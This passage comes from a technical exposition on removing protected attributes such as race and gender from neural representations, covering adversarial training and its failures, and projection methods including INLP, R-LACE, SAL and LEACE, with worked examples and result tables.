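The tweets for race came from a corpus of 59.2 million tweets by 2.8 million users. Each tweet is labeled with a group based on the author's location and the words in the tweet, so "race" here largely means dialect. The tweets for gender and age came from a smaller collection by 436 users, whom annotators had looked up on LinkedIn.

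Elazar and Goldberg balanced the data so that each group wrote half of the tweets for each value of y. Guessing z therefore succeeds 50% of the time, and knowing z does not help predict y.

Their encoder was an LSTM, a network that reads a tweet word by word and updates a vector after each word. The final vector, h, has 300 numbers. The task predictor and the adversary each had one hidden layer, and gradient reversal trained the encoder to defeat the adversary. They then froze the encoder and trained the attacker on the h vectors of the same training tweets. This was meant to be the hardest case for the attacker, because the adversary had helped remove z from these same vectors.

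When the encoder was trained to predict sentiment without an adversary, the attacker identified race correctly 64.5% of the time. When an adversary was added, the adversary's accuracy fell to about 50%, the level of guessing, and stayed there. After 50 passes through the data it was 49.0%, but the attacker reached 56.0%. The test set contained 10,000 tweets, so if these are independent, chance alone would rarely move the result by more than one point. Adversarial training removed more than half of the attacker's advantage over guessing and lowered sentiment accuracy by 2.7 points.

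The attacker reached 59.7% accuracy on another 166,000 tweets from the same corpus that were not used in adversarial training. In the mention task, it predicted race with 63.1% accuracy, down from 71.5% without an adversary.

Elazar and Goldberg tried to strengthen the adversary by adding hidden units, increasing the weight λ on hiding z, and using several adversaries at once. The table gives the attacker's accuracy, showing the best result for adversaries with more hidden units and the best for those with a higher λ.

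| Training | Race (sentiment task) | Gender (mention task) | Age (mention task) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 64.5% | 60.1% | 59.4% |
| One adversary, 300 units, λ = 1 | 56.0% | 58.5% | 57.3% |
| Larger adversary (500 to 8,000 units) | 56.2% | 55.4% | 54.3% |
| Heavier adversary (λ from 1.5 to 5) | 57.3% | 54.9% | 53.2% |
| Five adversaries | 54.8% | 54.1% | 55.7% |

No single change was best for all three attributes, and none reduced the attacker's accuracy to 50%. Strengthening the adversarial training also made it unstable. With λ = 5, the encoder for race never learned to predict sentiment, and training on the main task failed again with ten adversaries.

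When sentiment and race were correlated in the training data, the attacker's accuracy was 73.5% without an adversary and 60.6% with one. Using five adversaries reduced it to 58.6%, but every larger adversary increased it, in one case to 69.4%. A larger adversary can detect z more accurately and still be less effective for training the encoder to hide it.

### Why a defeated adversary proves little

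An adversary's score describes one set of weights at one moment in training, while the encoder is still changing. Suppose h has two numbers, and the encoder represents group A as (1, 0) and group B as (−1, 0). The adversary learns to use only the first number. If the encoder then switches to (0, 1) and (0, −1), the first number is zero for everyone, so the adversary does no better than guessing, even though a new classifier would separate the groups perfectly.

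The adversary would eventually learn to use the second number, but by then the encoder may have changed again. The attacker's task is easier because h stays fixed while the attacker trains.

Elazar and Goldberg did not check whether this happened in their networks, but their design rules out some other explanations. The attacker used the same architecture and data as the adversary, so the result can't be explained by a more powerful kind of classifier or more data.

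They also tested whether the encoder had hidden z only in tweets it had memorized. They trained attackers on 90% of the original training tweets and tested them on the other 10%. If the encoder had hidden z completely in the training tweets, these attackers should have done no better than chance. Their accuracy ranged from 58.1% for gender to 64.3% for race in the mention task.

Some of the leak may come from rare words. Elazar and Goldberg compared tweets that nearly all of ten attackers classified correctly with tweets on which the attackers were evenly split. The words found only in the consistently classified tweets were rarer, which fits their suggestion that training had adjusted these words' vectors too few times to hide z. Most of the leak came from the part of the encoder that combines the words. Elazar and Goldberg took an encoder trained against five adversaries and replaced parts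 of it with the same parts from an encoder trained without an adversary. Replacing the part that combines the words raised the attacker's accuracy from 54.8% to 67.8%, while replacing only the word vectors raised it to 59.3%.

Coavoux and colleagues acknowledged that a failed attack does not prove h safe, since their own test used only one kind of network.

### New authors and new kinds of text

An attacker can also succeed without learning anything general about gender or age. The collection with 436 users supplied about 160,000 training tweets, or roughly 370 per user. If tweets by one person appear in both the training and the test data, the attacker may learn only that person's favourite subjects.

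Barrett, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, including Elazar, investigated this in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes Revisited* (2019). They repeated the mention task for gender and age, and tested the attackers on tweets by authors who were not in the training data. They then tested the same attackers on other collections without retraining them. All the test sets were balanced, so guessing would again give 50% accuracy.

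| Test data | Age, no adversary | Age, with adversary | Gender, no adversary | Gender, with adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New authors, same collection | 67.9% | 53.5% | 56.8% | 53.7% |
| 100 other Twitter users | – | – | 50.9% | 52.6% |
| Another Twitter collection | – | – | 51.6% | 50.7% |
| Blogs | 50.6% | 55.1% | 50.9% | 50.0% |
| Hotel reviews | 51.0% | 50.3% | 50.4% | 49.3% |
| Other social media | 50.3% | 50.2% | 50.3% | 48.3% |

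A little information about author attributes still leaked for new authors from the same collection. On other collections, the attackers mostly did little better than guessing, except for age in blogs. They did no better there when the model was trained without an adversary, even though the age attacker had then reached 67.9% on new authors from the same collection. Barrett and colleagues concluded that the attackers had relied on correlations specific to one sample, which would not bias decisions about new samples.

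That conclusion does not contradict the 59.7%, because Barrett and colleagues did not repeat the experiments on race. The race data came from millions of users, so an attacker had far less opportunity to learn individuals' habits. The race labels also depended partly on the words in the tweets, and authors who share a dialect tend to share vocabulary and spelling. An attacker could therefore plausibly predict race from new tweets even though most of the signal for gender and age did not carry over to new text. But the new tweets for race came from the same corpus as the old ones, and Elazar and Goldberg do not say whether they retrained the attacker on them. Neither paper shows that the race attacker would work on another corpus.

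The two tests also measure somewhat different things. Barrett and colleagues tested whether a rule learned on one collection works on another, which matters if the concern is that a deployed classifier has learned such a rule. An eavesdropper with labelled hotel reviews would train a new attacker on those reviews, and that attacker could be more successful than the results in the table. Barrett and colleagues described their results as "orthogonal" to the main finding of 2018, that adversarial training does not always remove an attribute.

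### Automated attackers on tables

Researchers had mostly tested the methods for tables against only a few attackers. Cerrato and colleagues tested eight of these methods in the same, much harder way on six datasets, including Adult and COMPAS, a set of criminal records used to study predictions of reoffending. For each method and dataset, they made 15 random splits into training and test data and tried 100 combinations of settings on each split. They then retrained the best model with eleven values of a weight γ, from 0, where only predicting y counts, to 1, where only hiding z counts.

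An automated machine-learning program (AutoML) then served as the attacker, searching for the combination of data preparation, classifier type and settings that best predicted z from h. The researchers measured its success on the test data. The experiment took about 225,000 model fits, plus another 110,000 for the attacker.

The result depended on how the encoder produced h:

| Encoder's output | Methods | Success of the automated attacker |
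|---|---|---|
| Deterministic: the same input always gives the same, finely graded h | Gradient reversal; prototypes; a network with an MMD penalty; a network built from reversible steps | Well above chance at many or all values of γ |
| Stochastic: the encoder draws h at random | Two variational autoencoders, one of them by Louizos and colleagues; a network with random binary units | Close to chance at high γ |
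| Quantized: the encoder rounds h to a few values | The same binary network without the randomness | Close to chance at high γ |

A deterministic network that leaked and the variational autoencoder of Louizos and colleagues both use the MMD penalty, so the penalty alone does not explain why their results differ. The binary network worked with and without randomness, which suggests that coarse rounding can be enough.

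Cerrato and colleagues read the original method as assigning each person to a prototype at random, but the software they used always returned the same continuous probabilities. The entry for prototypes is therefore weak evidence about an owner who does assign people at random.

The eight methods were about equally good when judged only by the fairness of their decisions. On COMPAS, gradient reversal gave fair decisions, but h still revealed ethnicity. Cerrato and colleagues suggest that a poor predictor of y can look fair when y and z are correlated, because it fails to pick up either.

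### What a deterministic network cannot remove

Cerrato and colleagues also proved a theorem that predicts these leaks. It concerns deterministic networks whose layers are one-to-one, meaning that two different inputs never produce the same output. If x is the input and h is the output of any such layer, then:

I(h; z) = I(x; z)

So the layer removes no information about z at all. The proof uses entropy, written H, which measures uncertainty in bits. Mutual information can be written in terms of it:

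I(x; z) = H(x) + H(z) − H(x, z)

A one-to-one layer maps distinct inputs to distinct outputs, so H(h) = H(x) and H(h, z) = H(x, z), and the mutual information with z stays the same. For example, dividing the first number for each of the eight applicants by 100 brings the groups much closer together, but the six distinct vectors remain distinct, so h still carries 0.5 bits about z.

The one-to-one condition is stricter than the theorem's wording suggests. A layer multiplies its input by weights and then applies an activation function to each result. Cerrato and colleagues require only the activation function to be one-to-one, and say that the result holds even when h has fewer numbers than x. But a layer that gives each applicant's first number a weight of 0 and the second a weight of 1 discards the first number, and with it all the information about z, whatever the activation function. For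 a finite set of people, almost any other choice of weights gives different inputs different outputs, so training would have to find such an exception exactly.

There are other ways out, which Cerrato and colleagues list:

- The common activation function ReLU turns every negative number into zero, so different inputs can give the same output. Their adversarial method still did not remove z consistently when they switched to ReLU.
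- Computers store numbers with limited precision. The logistic function maps 40 and 50 to different values in theory, but standard double-precision arithmetic rounds both to exactly 1. Quantized methods do this kind of rounding deliberately and far more coarsely.
- Random noise lets the same input produce different values of h, so h no longer identifies the input.

The theorem is about the information present in h, which may be more than a classifier can extract. Moving the groups closer together leaves I(h; z) unchanged, but a classifier trained on limited data may then fail to tell them apart. As an extreme case, suppose every person in a dataset has a different x and a coin toss decides each person's group. Within that dataset x determines z, so a one-to-one encoder keeps all the information about z, but no classifier could use it to predict a new person's group. Barrett and colleagues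 ran a similar test by shuffling the gender and age labels in their tweet data, and their attackers' accuracy was between 49.5% and 50.3%.

The theorem alone therefore does not show that a deterministic h is dangerous. The automated attackers provide stronger evidence, because they predicted z for people outside their training data.

### Attackers since 2025

Similar tests on other kinds of data have since had mixed results. *Age Predictors Through the Lens of Generalization, Bias Mitigation, and Interpretability* (2026) comes closest to repeating the pattern Elazar and Goldberg found. The correlation between the predicted and actual attribute gradually fell during adversarial training, but a separate logistic regression trained afterwards still recovered considerable information about the attribute. A stronger adversary usually reduced the amount recovered.

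How much of z can be recovered depends on the attacker. *FairSplit* (2026) divides h into a part meant to contain z and a "fair" part. With frozen vectors from CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, linear classifiers predicted z from the fair part with 50% to 64% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%, but a nonlinear network recovered z in every setting. *FairNVT* (2026) adds noise to the part of an image representation that carries z. Attackers with more hidden layers recovered more of z here too, though z remained much harder to predict than without the method.

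*Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) reports that gradient reversal brought a linear attacker's score down to 0.542, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. The score is the probability that the attacker ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other. Because the attacker was linear, a nonlinear network might still find a leak, as one did in *FairSplit*. *Simple and Effective Specialized Representations for Fair Classifiers* (2025) is more encouraging, because its method also worked well against deep networks even though its guarantee covers only linear attackers.

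By then, some researchers working on text had abandoned adversarial training. *BLIND* (2022) calls it "highly unstable and impractical" for the paper's task, and says that methods Ravfogel and colleagues published in 2020 and 2022 reduce leakage more effectively.

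## Projecting a concept out of frozen embeddings

Adversarial training requires training the encoder, but many people who work with text start from a word embedding that someone else has already computed from a large body of text. A word embedding is a file that assigns a fixed vector to each word. One popular file, built from Google News articles with word2vec, has 300 numbers for each of 3 million English words and phrases. Later, people downloaded whole language models such as BERT and used their vectors in much the same way.

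When the encoder is frozen, removing an attribute means editing the vectors it has already produced, which no longer requires a task label y. *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?* (Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues, 2016) points out that a word embedding contains no individuals and has no predefined classification task. The paper cites the framework of Dwork and colleagues among earlier work on fair classification, but says it is unclear how to apply any of that work without a task.

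### A gender direction from ten pairs of words

In a word embedding, words with similar meanings have nearby vectors, and the difference between two vectors can represent a relation. The vector for "man" minus the vector for "woman" is close to "king" minus "queen". Bolukbasi and colleagues found that it is also close to "computer programmer" minus "homemaker". They worried that a search engine using such vectors to find computer science students might rank John's web page above Mary's, even if the pages differed only in the names.

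"Man Is to Computer Programmer as Woman Is to Homemaker?" finds a direction for gender using ten pairs of words, such as she and he, daughter and son, and Mary and John. Subtracting one word's vector from the other's in each pair gives ten differences. These are not quite parallel, partly because words have several meanings ("man" can be a verb or an exclamation). The paper therefore uses principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. One direction explains far more of the variation than any other. If g is the vector of length 1 in that direction, the gender component of a word with vector h is the dot product h · g, which multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results.

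The first correction, neutralizing, deletes this component from a word and rescales the rest to length 1:

h ← ( h − (h · g) g ) / ‖ h − (h · g) g ‖

The projection applies only to words that should be neutral, such as "nurse". Words that are gendered by definition, such as "queen", keep their gender component. Bolukbasi and colleagues used dictionary definitions to pick out 218 such words, then trained a linear classifier on that list to extend it to 6,449 words from the full vocabulary.

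The second correction, equalizing, deals with pairs such as "grandmother" and "grandfather". Even after neutralizing, "babysit" can be closer to "grandmother", because the two words differ in more than their gender component. Equalizing replaces everything outside the gender direction with the pair's average, and then gives the two words opposite gender components of equal size. Here is an invented example with three numbers per word, in which g is the first axis:

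| | babysit | grandmother | grandfather |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (0.28, 0.77, 0.58) | (0.48, 0.60, 0.64) | (−0.60, 0.48, 0.64) |
| After neutralizing | (0, 0.80, 0.60) | unchanged | unchanged |
| After equalizing | (0, 0.80, 0.60) | (0.55, 0.54, 0.64) | (−0.55, 0.54, 0.64) |

The usual measure of similarity between two vectors of length 1 is their dot product. At first, "babysit" has a similarity of 0.96 to "grandmother" and 0.57 to "grandfather". Neutralizing changes these to 0.86 and 0.77, and equalizing makes both 0.82.

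To test the result, Bolukbasi and colleagues generated 150 analogies to the pair she and he, and asked ten crowd workers to judge each one. In the original embedding, 19% of the analogies showed a gender stereotype according to at least half of the workers. After both corrections, the figure was 6%. The completion of "he is to doctor as she is to" changed from "nurse" to "physician". Scores on three standard tests of embedding quality changed by less than half a point.

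They knew that gender could also affect the relation between two neutral words. "Receptionist" was closer to "softball" than to "football", apparently because both "receptionist" and "softball" had female associations. After the corrections, "receptionist" moved down the list of occupations closest to "softball". But they had no ground truth for such indirect effects and offered this as a promising example, not a measurement.

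Bolukbasi and colleagues credit Ben Schmidt with independently proposing, in 2015, to delete gender directions. His method removed one direction for each pair of gendered words.

### Recovering gender from the neighbours

Gonen and Goldberg (2019) argued in *Lipstick on a Pig* that these corrections mostly hide the bias. Deleting one direction changes how close "nurse" is to "she", but it barely changes how close it is to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", so words that shared a stereotype still cluster together. Just as postcodes can reveal ethnicity after the ethnicity column is deleted, the rest of the vector can still reveal a word's gender association.

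They tested the corrected embedding of Bolukbasi and colleagues and GN-GloVe, an embedding trained from scratch to concentrate gender in the last number of each vector so that users could drop that number. They left out words that are gendered by definition and used each remaining word's original position along the difference between "he" and "she" as its gender label.

In the first test, a clustering program sorted the 500 most male-biased and 500 most female-biased words into two groups by the closeness of their embeddings alone. In the second, a nonlinear classifier trained on 1,000 strongly biased words predicted the gender label of 4,000 others. Random guessing would be right half the time in both tests.

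| Embedding | Clusters match gender | Classifier's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Google News, original | 99.9% | 98.25% |
| Google News, neutralized and equalized | 92.5% | 88.88% |
| Standard GloVe | 100% | 98.65% |
| GN-GloVe | 85.6% | 96.53% |

Gonen and Goldberg also counted the male-biased words among each word's nearest neighbours. In the original Google News embedding, this count had a correlation of 0.741 with the word's own bias, and the corrections only reduced it to 0.686.

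The first two tests show that a program could still learn a stereotype from some words and extend it to others. Gonen and Goldberg give the example of a classifier that learns from biased data to prefer men's CVs without any explicit mention of gender. The tests don't show that any decision became unfair, and because they use the most stereotyped words in the vocabulary, they provide little evidence about an average word.

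### One classifier after another

If gender is spread over many directions, people are unlikely to think of them all. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, let classifiers find them. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), works like this when z has two values:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict z from h. It has a vector of weights, w, and its score for h is the dot product w · h.
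2. Delete the part of h that lies along w, by replacing h with Ph, where P = I − w wᵀ / (wᵀ w). Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged.
3. Train a new linear classifier on the new vectors and delete its direction too.
4. Continue until a new classifier does no better than always guessing the larger group.

The vectors with w · h = 0 form the nullspace of w, which gives the method its name. After step 2, every vector lies in this nullspace, so the first classifier gives them all the same score. The projection is orthogonal, so it moves each vector to the closest point in the nullspace.

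The goal is linear guardedness, which means that no linear classifier should predict z better than a rule that ignores h. This is much narrower than Elazar and Goldberg's definition, which covered every classifier. *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters, 2025) describes the restriction to linear classifiers as a more tractable alternative that many researchers adopted once adversarial removal was deemed unsuccessful.

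One round is rarely enough, because several directions can each predict z to some degree. INLP combines the projections into one because the final h must lie in every classifier's nullspace, so that none of them can use it to predict z.

Doing one projection after another does not guarantee that by itself. Take the vector (1, 1) and delete the direction (1, 0), which leaves (0, 1). Deleting the direction (1, 1) next gives (−0.5, 0.5), and the first number is no longer zero. INLP avoids this because each classifier learns from vectors that have already lost the earlier directions. If training starts from weights of zero, every step adds some multiple of a training vector to w. None of those vectors has a component along an earlier direction, so w can't acquire one either. The directions w₁, …, wₙ are therefore at right angles to each other, and with each scaled to length 1 the combined projection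 is:

P = I − w₁w₁ᵀ − w₂w₂ᵀ − … − wₙwₙᵀ

Multiplying the separate matrices would give the same P in exact arithmetic, but rounding errors build up over many rounds, so the software adds up the deleted directions and computes P from the sum. The owner can then apply this one matrix to any new vector from the same encoder.

### When to stop

Ravfogel and colleagues describe the process as ending when no further classifier can be trained, but their algorithm takes the number of rounds as an input, and they call their choice in one experiment "somehow arbitrary". Stopping too early leaves z linearly predictable, while stopping too late deletes directions unrelated to z. When z is binary, each round removes one dimension, so running as many rounds as h has dimensions would reduce h to zeros. *Shielded Representations* (2023) lists this gradual loss of dimensions as a limitation of INLP and uses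 it to motivate a method with nonlinear classifiers.

A fixed number of rounds can also be too few. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) applied INLP to the vectors of five language models, with z recording whether a statement was correct. After 32 rounds, a classifier still scored between 0.58 and 0.75, depending on the model, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Removing the first direction lowered the score the most, and later removals had less and less effect.

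### What INLP owes to earlier methods

Ravfogel and colleagues present INLP as a combination of two earlier approaches. The projection comes from the work on gender directions that Bolukbasi and colleagues began, and the idea of learning from labelled data what to remove comes from adversarial training. Elazar and Goldberg were among Ravfogel's co-authors on *Null It Out*, which cites their 2018 attacker test and argues that adversarial methods are hard to train and depend on a main task. This makes them a poor fit for pretrained word embeddings.

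The paper acknowledges a third related work, *Cleaning the Null Space* (Xu, Cao and colleagues, 2017), which is about privacy. A client wants a company to be able to predict y from some data but not a confidential z. If the company's predictor begins with a linear step, some directions in the data don't affect that step's output, and the client can delete them while changing the prediction little or not at all.

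A companion paper, *Enhancing the Privacy of Predictors* (Xu, Shah and colleagues, 2017), gives a small example. Each client has two numbers, y is the first minus the second, and z is the first plus twice the second. Clients with (3, 1) and (4, 2) both have y = 2, but their z values are 5 and 8. Moving along the direction (1, 1) doesn't change y, and deleting that direction turns both clients' data into (1, −1). The company can still compute y exactly, but it can't tell which client has which z.

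Xu and colleagues remove what the classifier for y doesn't use, whereas INLP keeps what the classifiers for z don't use. Ravfogel and colleagues call the earlier method "similar in spirit" but say it falls short for their purpose because it isn't designed to remove z exhaustively and leaves z in place wherever the classifier for y uses it. They add that it needs a known task, which a word embedding doesn't have.

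Xu and colleagues had also considered an attacker who knows the cleaning procedure, cleans some training data and learns to predict z from it. They counted a test case as completely private if the attacker would have done better to ignore the cleaned data and predict from the average client. On a dataset of images with one label to predict and five to hide, 81.8% of cases were completely private when the attacker used an old predictor of z, and 51.0% were when the attacker trained a new one. A year later, Elazar and Goldberg made the same kind of comparison for adversarial training.

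### INLP on the eight applicants

We can run INLP by hand on the eight applicants from the first section. We set z to 1 for group A and −1 for group B, and use least squares as the linear classifier, which chooses w to minimize the sum of (z − w · h)². This gives w = (0.5, −0.5), so INLP deletes the direction (1, −1).

The negative weight is useful even though the second number is balanced across the groups. Within each group, people with a positive second number tend to have a higher first number, so subtracting the second number cancels some of that variation and makes the difference between the groups clearer.

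Deleting the direction (1, −1) replaces both of an applicant's numbers with their average. Group A moves to (2, 2), (1, 1), (0, 0) and (−1, −1), and group B to (1, 1), (0, 0), (−1, −1) and (−2, −2). The group means move from (1, 0) and (−1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5). A new classifier can still guess the group correctly for five of the eight applicants, one fewer than before, so a second round is needed.

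All the vectors now lie on the line through (1, 1), so that is the second direction. Deleting it leaves every vector at (0, 0), which removes the group and all other information. A lender could still predict repayment correctly for seven people after the first round, but can only guess after the second. The mean squared change to h is 1 after the first round and 4 after the second, and 4 is the average squared length of the original vectors.

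INLP didn't have to lose this much. Deleting only the first number would have made the group means equal in one step and left repayment fully predictable. The least-squares classifier picked another direction because the best direction for predicting z is not always the best one to delete. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) proved this for least squares and concluded that INLP may remove more dimensions than necessary. Later methods do less damage, and one computes the smallest possible change.

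With two dimensions, the second round was bound to remove everything. A 300-dimensional word embedding would still have at least 265 dimensions left after 35 rounds with a two-valued z.

### Results on word embeddings

For their main test on word embeddings, Ravfogel and colleagues took the 150,000 most common words in GloVe, another widely used embedding. From these they chose the 7,500 most male-biased words, the 7,500 most female-biased words and 7,500 neutral ones. They measured bias by a word's position along the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she". They then ran INLP for 35 rounds. The classifiers had to separate three classes, so each round could remove more than one direction.

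A linear classifier could tell male-biased from female-biased words with 100% accuracy before INLP and 49.3% after it. The first figure was expected because the labels came from a linear rule. Ravfogel and colleagues also compared ten rounds of INLP with deleting the differences between the ten word pairs of 2016. A linear classifier still reached 80.7% accuracy after the hand-picked directions were removed, but only 54.4% after ten rounds of INLP. A linear classifier could therefore recover much of the gender information that Gonen and Goldberg had found with a nonlinear one, because the hand-picked directions had missed it.

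INLP also did well on the clustering test, lowering a score for the overlap between two clusters and the two genders from 100% to 0.31%. After INLP, three standard tests of whether male and female names lie closer to stereotyped words, such as those for career and family, no longer showed a significant difference. All three had remained significant after the earlier corrections.

Two results were weaker. The correlation between a profession's original bias and the bias of its neighbours fell only from 0.852 to 0.734, and a neural network with one hidden layer could still predict gender with 85.0% accuracy. Ravfogel and colleagues expected the network to succeed, since INLP is only meant to stop linear classifiers. They add in a footnote that a nonlinear classifier of the type Gonen and Goldberg had used did no better than chance. Anyone who had tried only that classifier would have wrongly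 concluded that the gender information was gone.

The same projection works on the output of a larger model. Ravfogel and colleagues froze a trained encoder, projected the concept out of its vectors and retrained only the last layer, for instance to predict people's occupations from their biographies.

### How much else is lost

One round can do only limited harm. Deleting a direction w of length 1 never increases the distance between two vectors, and reduces it by at most the difference between their components along w. Two words that are equally male-biased along w stay exactly the same distance apart. Ravfogel and colleagues listed the three nearest neighbours of 40 random words before and after INLP, and saw no significant damage. For example, the neighbours of "couch" were "sofa", "sitting" and "bed" before, and "sofa", "couches" and "loveseat" after.

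In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) counted the changes in those lists and compared them with the changes from a simpler method, which deletes only the difference between the group means. For the eight applicants, this would mean deleting the first number. With two classes of words, this single projection reduced a linear classifier's accuracy to 50.6%, while INLP needed 14 rounds to reach that level.

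| Measure on GloVe | INLP, 35 rounds | Difference between means |
|---|---|---|
| Changed neighbours of random words | 43 of 120 | 8 of 120 |
| Changed neighbours of given names | 56 of 66 | 24 of 66 |
| Accuracy of a neural network predicting gender | 85.0% | 81.6% |

So about a third of the random words' neighbours changed, although many of the new ones are as sensible as those of "couch". Given names were affected more. The neighbours of "Sophia" changed from "Anna", "Lydia" and "Julia" to "Hagia", "Antipolis" and "Topkapi". Some change is unavoidable, since gender is a large part of what given names have in common. But the simpler method changed less than half as many neighbours, and the extra rounds of INLP did not add protection against the neural network.

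After INLP, the correlation between word-vector similarity and human similarity judgments on the SimLex-999 test rose from 0.373 to 0.489. Ravfogel and colleagues found this surprising because a projection can only lose information. They speculated that many words have a large gender component that does not affect human judgments of similarity, but left the question open.

Haghighatkhah and colleagues found that most of the rise came between the 8th and 14th rounds, when the linear classifier's accuracy was already close to chance. When they removed 35 random directions instead, the correlation averaged 0.447. When they removed the direction between the means and 34 random ones, it averaged 0.478, with a 95% interval that includes INLP's result. The improvement therefore came mainly from having fewer dimensions and had little to do with gender.

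This matters most to researchers who use INLP to find out what a model relies on by removing a concept and checking whether performance drops. If a third of the neighbours of unrelated words have also changed, a drop could come from losing the concept or from those other changes.

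## Computing the smallest linear change that removes a concept

INLP can delete far more of h than necessary, as it did with the eight applicants. From 2022 on, several research groups looked for a linear change that removes z from frozen vectors and does less damage. By 2023 they had a formula for the smallest such change, which doesn't require training a classifier.

### A projection against a linear classifier

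In INLP, each classifier tries to predict z as well as it can, and the projection simply deletes its weights. In *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel and colleagues instead searched for the projection that leaves even the best classifier with a large error. Their method, R-LACE (relaxed linear adversarial concept erasure), goes back to an adversarial game, which they describe as a special case of the one Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014. The encoder is now frozen, so the only thing left to adjust is a projection P of its output. The opponent is a linear classifier with weights w:

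max over P, min over w: Σ loss( z, w · Ph )

The sum runs over the training data. P must be an orthogonal projection that deletes exactly K directions, and the owner chooses K. The objective has no reconstruction term because deleting one direction out of 300 cannot harm the rest of h much.

If the loss is squared error and the data have a mean of zero, the game has an exact solution with K = 1:

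P = I − c cᵀ / (cᵀ c), with c = Σ z · h

The vector c is the covariance between h and z, multiplied by the number of people. Once P removes c, no direction in h covaries with z, so the best classifier has w = 0. No projection can make the best classifier do worse than this, because w = 0 is always an option.

For the eight applicants, with z = 1 for group A and −1 for group B, c is (8, 0), so P deletes the first number. The best classifier's total squared error is 4 on the original vectors, 6.67 after one round of INLP and 8 after deleting the first number. INLP does worse because it deletes the direction of the classifier's weights, which are (Σ h hᵀ)⁻¹ c. Multiplying by the inverse matrix generally changes the direction of c when the numbers in h are correlated. Ravfogel and colleagues also showed that INLP would solve the game if each round replaced the ordinary classifier with partial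 least squares, which maximizes covariance with z.

For logistic regression they had no exact solution, so they turned to gradient steps. But a small step away from a projection usually gives a matrix that is no longer a projection. For example, the average of "delete the first number" and "delete the second number" is a matrix that halves both. They therefore allowed P to be any weighted average of projections that delete K directions. These are the symmetric matrices whose eigenvalues lie between 0 and 1 and add up to n − K, where n is the number of entries in h. (The paper prints K for this sum, which would describe projections that keep only K directions.) The larger set is convex and has a name, the Fantope. Training repeats three steps:

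1. Change w slightly to lower the loss.
2. Change P slightly to raise it.
3. Move P back to the nearest matrix in the Fantope, by shifting all its eigenvalues by the same amount and cutting them off at 0 and 1.

After every 1,000 batches, the program freezes P, trains the classifier until it stops improving, and records the classifier's loss. At the end, it selects the P with the highest recorded loss and rounds it to a true projection. This builds a check similar to Elazar and Goldberg's attacker test into training, so the program is unlikely to select a P whose loss was high only because the classifier was badly trained.

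The relaxation makes the set of matrices convex, but the game is still hard to solve. An early version of the paper claimed that the order of max and min made no difference. David Schneider-Joseph, later a co-author of LEACE, pointed out the error: the loss is convex in P as well as in w. The corrected paper says that the alternating steps may not converge.

They worked well in practice all the same. On GloVe word vectors, deleting one direction brought a linear classifier's accuracy on gender down to nearly chance, while INLP had not got there after 20 directions. Ravfogel and colleagues also used a collection of short biographies from the web, labelled with gender and profession. They took the vector that a frozen BERT produces for each biography, removed gender, and then trained new linear classifiers for both labels:

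| Change to BERT's vectors | Accuracy for gender | Accuracy for profession |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.8% | 79.9% |
| INLP, 1 direction | 99.3% | 79.6% |
| INLP, 50 directions | 52.0% | 71.3% |
| R-LACE, 1 direction | 52.2% | 79.2% |
| Always guessing the commonest label | 53.5% | 30.0% |

They also fine-tuned BERT with gradient reversal for comparison. The adversaries' accuracy ended up close to chance, as it had in 2018, but new classifiers recovered gender with 98.0% accuracy when BERT had been trained against a nonlinear adversary and 99.4% when the adversary was linear.

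### Deleting the covariance directly

*Gold Doesn't Always Glitter* (Shao, Ziser and Cohen, 2022) works directly with the covariance instead of solving a game. Its method, spectral attribute removal (SAL), starts with the cross-covariance matrix Cov(h, z), which has a row for each number in h and a column for each number in z. If the concept has several values, as language does, z has a zero-or-one entry for each value. A singular value decomposition of the matrix finds pairs of directions, one in h and one in z, and ranks them by how strongly they covary. SAL deletes the top k directions from h, whereas related techniques such as canonical correlation analysis keep the top directions.

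If z has only two values, the matrix contains a single direction in h, the difference between the group means. Haghighatkhah and colleagues delete the same direction in mean projection, the one-step method that changed fewer of a word's neighbours than INLP did. So for two groups and centred data, SAL, mean projection and the least-squares version of the game all give the same orthogonal projection, which turns an applicant with (a, b) into (0, b).

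One result from Shao and colleagues doesn't seem to fit this. On GloVe, deleting the first direction did not change how accurately a linear classifier predicted gender, and accuracy fell to 50.2% only when the second was deleted. This is probably because the program did not subtract the averages before computing the matrix. The first direction would then represent something that male-biased and female-biased words have in common, and the second would represent the difference between them.

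With more than two groups, the owner has to choose k, the number of directions to delete. Shao and colleagues stop deleting when the strongest direction covaries with z more than α times as strongly as the next one, for some threshold α. This may leave directions that covary weakly with z.

### What linear guardedness requires

None of this yet shows that every linear classifier must fail. In 2020, Ravfogel and colleagues defined linear guardedness in terms of accuracy. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) replaced accuracy with cross-entropy, the loss that logistic regression minimizes, and required h to reduce it by less than a small amount ε.

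Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, extended the definition to every loss that is convex in the classifier's output. They proved that the following statements are equivalent:

- For every convex loss, the best linear classifier does no better than one that ignores h.
- Every group has the same mean h.
- Every number in h has zero covariance with z.

The second and third statements are close to being the same thing. If a column of z is 1 for the members of group j and 0 for everyone else, its covariance with the i-th number in h is:

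Cov(h_i, z_j) = (share of people in group j) × (mean of h_i in group j − mean of h_i overall)

No group is empty, so the covariance is zero exactly when the two means agree.

Now suppose the group means are equal. A linear classifier's average prediction for a group is its prediction at the group's mean, so the average prediction is the same for every group. With a convex loss, each group's average loss is at least as large as the loss on its average prediction (Jensen's inequality). The classifier therefore does no better than one that gives everybody this shared average prediction.

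For the other direction, it is enough to look at cross-entropy. Take two groups, with z equal to 0 or 1, and let p be the predicted probability that z = 1. At the classifier's best weights, the average of (p − z) must be zero, and so must the average of (p − z) · h. If the best classifier ignores h, then p is the same for everyone, and the first condition makes it equal to the share of people with z = 1. The second condition becomes:

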